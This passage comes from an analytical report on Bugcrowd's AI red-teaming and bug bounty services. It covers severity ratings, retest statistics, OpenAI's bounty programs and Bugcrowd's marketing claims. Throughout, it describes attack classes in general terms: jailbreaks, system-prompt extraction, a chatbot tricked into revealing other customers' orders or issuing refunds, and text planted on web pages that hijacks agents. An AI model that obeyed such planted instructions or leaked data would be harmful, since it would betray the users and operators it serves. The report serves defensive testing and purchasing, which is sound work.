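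One possible argument for the 2023 default is that a jailbreak shows the model's safeguards are weak, and that an attacker may build something worse on it. That is a reason to keep testing, and if the testers then reach an order or a refund, they can rate that result. In ITPro's *Inside Bugcrowd's plans to “demystify” AI security with new vulnerability reporting scheme*, Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, described the VRT more modestly, as a way to simplify conversations about scope and impact. Bugcrowd advises customers to weigh its ratings against their own.

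Microsoft's scale also has a gap. If the chatbot pays an attacker a refund they aren't owed, the shop loses money, but the prompt injection ratings don't clearly apply because no other user loses data and the attacker doesn't act on anyone else's behalf. The shop should rate such a finding by how much an attacker could take before someone notices.

Labels can also distort the rating of the second finding. If the chatbot reveals a stranger's order because the order API never checks who is making the request, a tester could file the flaw as an IDOR. VRT 1.17 rates an IDOR that lets someone view sensitive information as P3 when the identifiers are easy to guess in sequence. The AI label rates what may be the same leak as P1. The shop should decide in advance that the data exposed and the number of people affected will override the label.

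The two companies disagree more directly about system prompts, the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model. VRT 1.17 rates a leaked system prompt as P2, and Cisco maps this kind of extraction to a separate entry on OWASP's 2025 list. Microsoft does not consider it a vulnerability. Both positions make sense for some prompts. YesWeHack's *Testing AI-powered systems at scale via Bug Bounty, part 2* describes extracted system prompts that exposed API keys and access credentials, which would be serious anywhere, but a prompt that only tells the chatbot to be friendly is hardly worth reporting.

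### Reporting and fixing

The shop can start fixing a P1 as soon as it appears on Bugcrowd's dashboard, before the final report arrives. As in a bias assessment, each finding needs the chatbot's version and the prompts. The report should also include the accounts used, the data reached or action triggered, and the reason for the rating. It should list how many times the testers tried the attack and how many times it worked, because the retest requires both counts.

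Bugcrowd warns that many AI flaws are behavioral and take several rounds of changes to fix. The shop could add a line to the system prompt forbidding the chatbot from discussing other people's orders. This is quick, but it works only if the model follows the instruction. A more reliable fix is to make the order lookup take the customer's identity from the login and reject requests for anyone else's orders. An attacker might still manipulate the chatbot, but the lookup would not return another customer's address.

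### How many clean attempts show a fix

Suppose the shop changes only the system prompt, and the attack now works 5% of the time. A retester tries it 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the retester would see every attempt fail 36% of the time, even though the flaw remains. At the 95% confidence level, twenty failed attempts are compatible with an attack that works up to about 14% of the time.

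To rule out a success rate of 5% or more at that confidence level, the retester needs enough attempts that an unbroken run of failures would be less than 5% likely:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 59

For 99% confidence the answer is 90. Rarer successes take many more attempts to rule out:

| Success rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
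| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Testers can't show that an attack's success rate is zero, however many attempts they make. How low the rate has to be depends on the harm and on how often an attacker can try. At a 1% success rate, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That may be tolerable if the attack produces an insult, but not if it reveals a customer's address.

The original success rate also matters. Twenty failures in a row after the repair are overwhelming evidence that something changed if the attack used to work 80% of the time, but weak evidence if it used to work 5% of the time.

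Each attempt should start in a fresh chat, on the version that customers will use. The retester should also vary the wording, since 59 failures of one prompt may only mean that a filter now recognizes that prompt. Software can do much of the repetition. Bugcrowd's AI Triage Assistant drafts retest templates for Nuclei, a tool that sends preset requests and checks the replies. The package includes only one report update, so the shop should finish its repairs and agree on the number of attempts before the retest starts.

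If the shop has moved the check into the order lookup, the retester can bypass the model and request another customer's order directly from the lookup. Ordinary code like this should reject the request every time, so a few well-chosen requests and a reading of the code are better evidence than hundreds of chats.

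## AI bug bounties, named customers and advertised results

An organization that runs a bug bounty has to decide in advance which flaws it will pay for, which is hard for an AI product. OpenAI opened the best-known AI bounty on Bugcrowd's platform in April 2023 and has been publicly revising which flaws it pays for since then.

### What OpenAI pays for

When the program launched, OpenAI (2023) offered between $200 for a minor flaw and $20,000 for an exceptional one, and had Bugcrowd manage submissions and rewards. Ordinary rewards followed the VRT priorities, from $200–$500 for a P4 to $2,000–$6,500 for a P1, according to GBHackers. A day after the launch, Fortune (2023) reported 14 flaws and an average payout of $1,287.50. That average overstates the typical reward, because most rewards were between $200 and $300 and one was $6,500.

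OpenAI would not pay for model safety issues, such as ChatGPT explaining how to do something dangerous. It explained in the program's rules, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Researchers had to report them through a separate form, unless a prompt also had a verifiable security impact on a service in scope.

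This makes commercial sense. An engineer can close a hole in a server with one fix, and OpenAI pays for it once. But after a model learns to refuse one jailbreak, a reworded version may still work, and every rewording could bring another claim. In December 2023, Bugcrowd gave jailbreaks a default rating of P1, which would have made each claim worth at least $2,000 at OpenAI's prices that year.

The rules also barred researchers from publishing what they reported. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told TechTarget that the ban was "shortsighted" and that the best researchers refuse to sign nondisclosure agreements for pay that isn't guaranteed. Although outsiders can count OpenAI's rewards, the ban prevents them from judging the flaws that were reported.

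In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for harms that don't meet the definition of a security flaw. Its first category is prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent, for example through text that an attacker has planted on a web page, and gets it to leak private data or do something else harmful. The program also covers:

- OpenAI agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale
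- other harmful actions by its agents, if the harm is plausible and material
- model output that reveals proprietary information about reasoning
- ways around account bans and anti-automation checks

OpenAI has dropped its blanket refusal to pay for safety problems. Jailbreaks are still out of scope, but it may pay for other problems case by case if they lead directly to user harm and it can fix them with discrete steps.

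OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in private programs, where it can define success exactly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a top prize of $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biology and chemistry safety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an ongoing version with a $50,000 prize. Participants apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The bank could copy this format by listing ten requests its chatbot must never grant and offering one prize for a prompt that gets it to grant all ten.

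### Current rewards and who triages

Reports of OpenAI's top reward conflict because they describe different programs and dates. OpenAI raised its maximum security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). In November 2026 it added bonuses and raised most ordinary rewards, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). OpenAI gave no figures when it announced its safety program, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum of $7,500.

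| Program | Highest reward | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | An exceptional critical flaw (other critical flaws in core products earn up to $30,000 before bonuses) |
| Safety Bug Bounty | $7,500 | A severe, consistently reproducible problem, reported with clear steps to reduce it |
| Bio Bounty Program (private) | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biosafety challenge |

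The bonuses go to researchers who write high-quality reports or have reached a higher tier of a new loyalty program. A reliable proof of concept matters most for quality, because it helps engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker can exploit it. OpenAI is also applying the new ranges to reports that were still waiting for a reward and topping up bounties it awarded in the 30 days before the announcement.

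OpenAI may move a report between its safety and security bug bounty programs. It treats access to data or features beyond a user's permissions as a security matter. Researchers who gain such access have reason to demonstrate it explicitly, because the maximum reward for a critical security flaw is at least four times the maximum for a safety report.

OpenAI's safety program runs on Bugcrowd, but OpenAI's own safety and security teams triage the reports. The program is therefore good evidence that Bugcrowd can host an AI bounty, but only weakly suggests that its engineers can judge AI findings. A buyer who wants Bugcrowd to triage reports would need to see examples from other programs.

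### The 50% rule

OpenAI accepts a hijacking report only if the attack is reproducible at least 50% of the time. Its announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, which makes a large difference. Suppose an attack really works 35% of the time, and a researcher tries it ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of five or more successes is:

1 − Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(10, k) × 0.35ᵏ × 0.65¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25

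An attack that is well below the threshold will therefore appear to meet it about a quarter of the time. The opposite error happens too, since an attack that works 60% of the time can have a bad run. More attempts reduce both errors:

| Attempts | Chance that a 35% attack reaches half | Chance that a 60% attack falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 17% |
| 20 | 12% | 13% |
| 50 | 2% | 6% |

These figures assume that the researcher reports every attempt. Someone who runs four batches of ten with the 35% attack has a 68% chance of getting at least one batch with five or more successes, and could submit only that batch. The triage team can prevent this by choosing a number of attempts in advance and rerunning the attack itself.

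A 50% threshold saves triage time and spares engineers from chasing attacks they can't reproduce. But an attack that succeeds too rarely to earn a bounty can still be dangerous. Hidden text on a popular web page that hijacks one agent in ten will hijack about 100 of the first 1,000 agents that read it. The shop in the pen test example might set the threshold at 50% for attacks that only change the chatbot's tone and at 5% for attacks that expose an order or trigger a refund, but it would then have to budget for more retesting.

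### What the named customers used

Bugcrowd names well-known organizations when it advertises its AI services, but public sources link only two of them to AI testing on its platform.

| Organization | What Bugcrowd says | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customer | Security and safety bounties |
| CDAO | Customer | The 2024 bias bounty and a separate security bounty |
| Google | "Experience working with" | Bounty payments through Bugcrowd |
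| Anthropic | "Experience working with" | Bounties on a rival platform, HackerOne |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | "Experience working with" | No description of the work |
| T-Mobile | Customer for security testing | A bug bounty |
| Netskope, Telstra | Customers for security testing | No product named |

The phrase "experience working with" comes from the July 2024 post in which Bugcrowd announced the bias categories in VRT 1.14. Three weeks earlier, Bugcrowd (2024) had announced that Google would use its platform to pay researchers who report flaws to Google's own bounty site. The documented work for Google is limited to these payments and doesn't include testing AI.

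Anthropic's public programs are on HackerOne. When Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks, it said its earlier invitation-only program for model safety also ran there. HackerOne was also the partner for the program described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and Anthropic now directs reports of ordinary vulnerabilities to a HackerOne bounty. Bugcrowd may have done private work for Anthropic, but a buyer shouldn't assume it tested Claude.

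Besides the bias bounty, CDAO used Bugcrowd for a one-year security bounty on public Defense Department websites, which it announced in *Continuous Bounty* (2023). Bugcrowd invited the researchers, and CDAO could also have them search the department's public systems for a specific critical flaw in less than 72 hours. On its AI red teaming page, Bugcrowd quotes CDAO's commitment to AI that is "safe, secure, reliable, and bias free", but labels the quotation with part of the title of the website bounty's announcement. The quoted sentence does not appear in that announcement.

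The OpenAI quotation on the same page comes from OpenAI's launch post of April 2023, before the bounty had produced any results, so it isn't a review of Bugcrowd's work either. OpenAI also uses other outside testers. In 2025 it named SpecterOps as its partner for simulated attacks on its infrastructure, and in November 2026 it announced a security sprint with a company called Cathedral.

Bugcrowd names no buyer of its AI Bias Assessments or AI Penetration Tests in its launch announcements or on its product pages. CDAO is the closest to a named buyer, but its bias bounty was a public contest held before Bugcrowd launched the private product. The launch release for AI pen tests mentions T-Mobile, Netskope and Telstra only as customers for whom the crowd had found more serious flaws than traditional methods. T-Mobile's security chief, quoted by AAP in a February 2024 company announcement, credits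 Bugcrowd with helping to relaunch a bug bounty and praises its triage team, but doesn't mention AI. On the AWS marketplace, Bugcrowd lists OpenAI, National Australia Bank, Indeed, USAA, Twilio and the Department of Homeland Security as customers of the company as a whole.

The AI pen test page has three customer quotations, from BeeBole, Softdocs and ActiveCampaign, and none of them mentions AI. According to a Bugcrowd case study, ActiveCampaign bought an ordinary crowd-powered pen test of its marketing platform.

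Bugcrowd may have customers it doesn't name, since few companies want to advertise that their chatbot needed testing for bias. A buyer therefore has to get references privately. The bank should ask to speak to a customer who bought the same AI product and to see a redacted report from that kind of test.

### "More high-impact vulnerabilities"

Bugcrowd says its approach has uncovered more high-impact vulnerabilities than traditional methods "for over a decade". Neither its release on bias assessments nor its release on AI pen tests cites a study, gives a number or defines traditional methods. Almost none of the work in that decade involved LLM applications, so the claim would be weak evidence about them even if it were well documented.

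Other figures don't show whether a crowd finds more flaws than a conventional test either. The ActiveCampaign test found more than 50 valid flaws, but without a traditional test of the same platform, nobody knows whether that is more than usual. In an interview with SiliconANGLE (2023), Bugcrowd's chief executive, Dave Gerry, used the figure "2x" for what customers find when software matches them with the right researchers. Even if that is right, it only measures the effect of good matching.

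The claim is plausible for the total number of flaws found, because a bounty that stays open for a year with hundreds of researchers will often find more than two consultants do in two weeks. But suppose, with invented figures, that the bounty finds 30 serious flaws in 52 weeks and the consultants find 10 in two. The consultants would then have found flaws more than eight times as fast. The better purchase depends on what each cost and how urgently the customer needed the results.

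A fair comparison would give both groups the same version of an application and the same budget, and have someone rate the findings without knowing who made them. The shop could run a small trial like this by splitting its budget between a pen test and a private bounty. It should run them at the same time, because a team that goes second will find fewer easy flaws.

### The $100 billion estimate

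Bugcrowd says in its bias assessment release that its customers found almost 23,000 high-impact vulnerabilities in 2023, "helping to prevent potential breach-related costs of up to $100 billion". A footnote cites Bugcrowd's platform data and IBM's report on the cost of data breaches, but doesn't show the calculation.

Dividing the two numbers gives a likely answer:

$100 billion / 23,000 ≈ $4.3 million per flaw

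IBM put the average cost of a data breach at $4.45 million in 2023. Bugcrowd appears to have multiplied its count of flaws by roughly that figure, as if each flaw would otherwise have caused a separate breach of average cost. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the company hasn't explained its method.

The assumption would be unrealistic. Bugcrowd had nearly 1,000 customers at the time, so each would have avoided, on average, about 23 breaches in one year, which together would have cost about $100 million. Attackers never exploit most flaws, and the owner may find a flaw by other means before an attacker does. If one flaw in a hundred would have led to an average breach, the same method would give a total of $1 billion. The words "up to" make the claim hard to disprove and useless for deciding how much to spend.

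The bank can better estimate what finding a flaw in its own chatbot is worth by multiplying the chance that someone would exploit the flaw by the damage that would follow. If a flaw has a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 loss before anyone else finds it, finding it now is worth about $10,000. Both inputs are guesses, but they are explicit, so the bank can debate them.

### Compliance claims and the rules behind them

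Bugcrowd also sells its AI tests as help with regulation. When it launched AI pen tests, it said that Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for AI red teaming "by all government agencies". Bugcrowd's *AI Pen Test Data Sheet* (2024) includes the same claim. Another Bugcrowd data sheet (2024) gives the order's number as 14410.

The order was narrower than that. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidelines for red teaming and required developers of the most powerful models to report their results to the government. It also called for recommendations on outside testing, including red teaming, for federal agencies' own use of AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but Bugcrowd still cited it on the AI pen test page in August 2026. The page also omitted the launch release's caveat that the order did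 not specify red-teaming methods.

In its bias assessment release, Bugcrowd cited a different rule, writing that as of March 2024 the government required its agencies to follow AI safety guidelines that included detecting data bias. This presumably refers to memo M-24-10, in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to look for discrimination in AI that affects people's rights. OMB replaced that memo with M-25-21 in April 2025.

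The memo M-25-21 concerns "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. An agency without access to the model or its data can test by sending queries and observing the answers, which is roughly what Bugcrowd's testers do. A crowdsourced test could therefore supply some of the evidence, but the memo doesn't require agencies to buy one.

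In federal purchasing, "bias" can now also mean political slant. Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A vendor that wants to sell a chatbot to the government may need evidence about its political slant, which Bugcrowd's eight bias types don't specifically cover.

On its AI red teaming page, Bugcrowd says its platform helps customers meet red teaming requirements in regulations such as the EU AI Act. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. This duty is relevant to OpenAI, but normally not to a shop that rents a model for its support chatbot. The Act's transparency rules do require that the shop's customers know they are talking to a machine.

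The bank may have further duties, because the Act classifies AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A chatbot that helps decide who gets a loan would probably qualify. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, and protect it against attacks such as data poisoning. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so the bank should check which date applies to its system.

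The provider must also check the training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A bias assessment can't replace that check because it covers only the system's answers. Before buying a test for compliance, the bank should ask Bugcrowd which article of the Act each part of the report would support.
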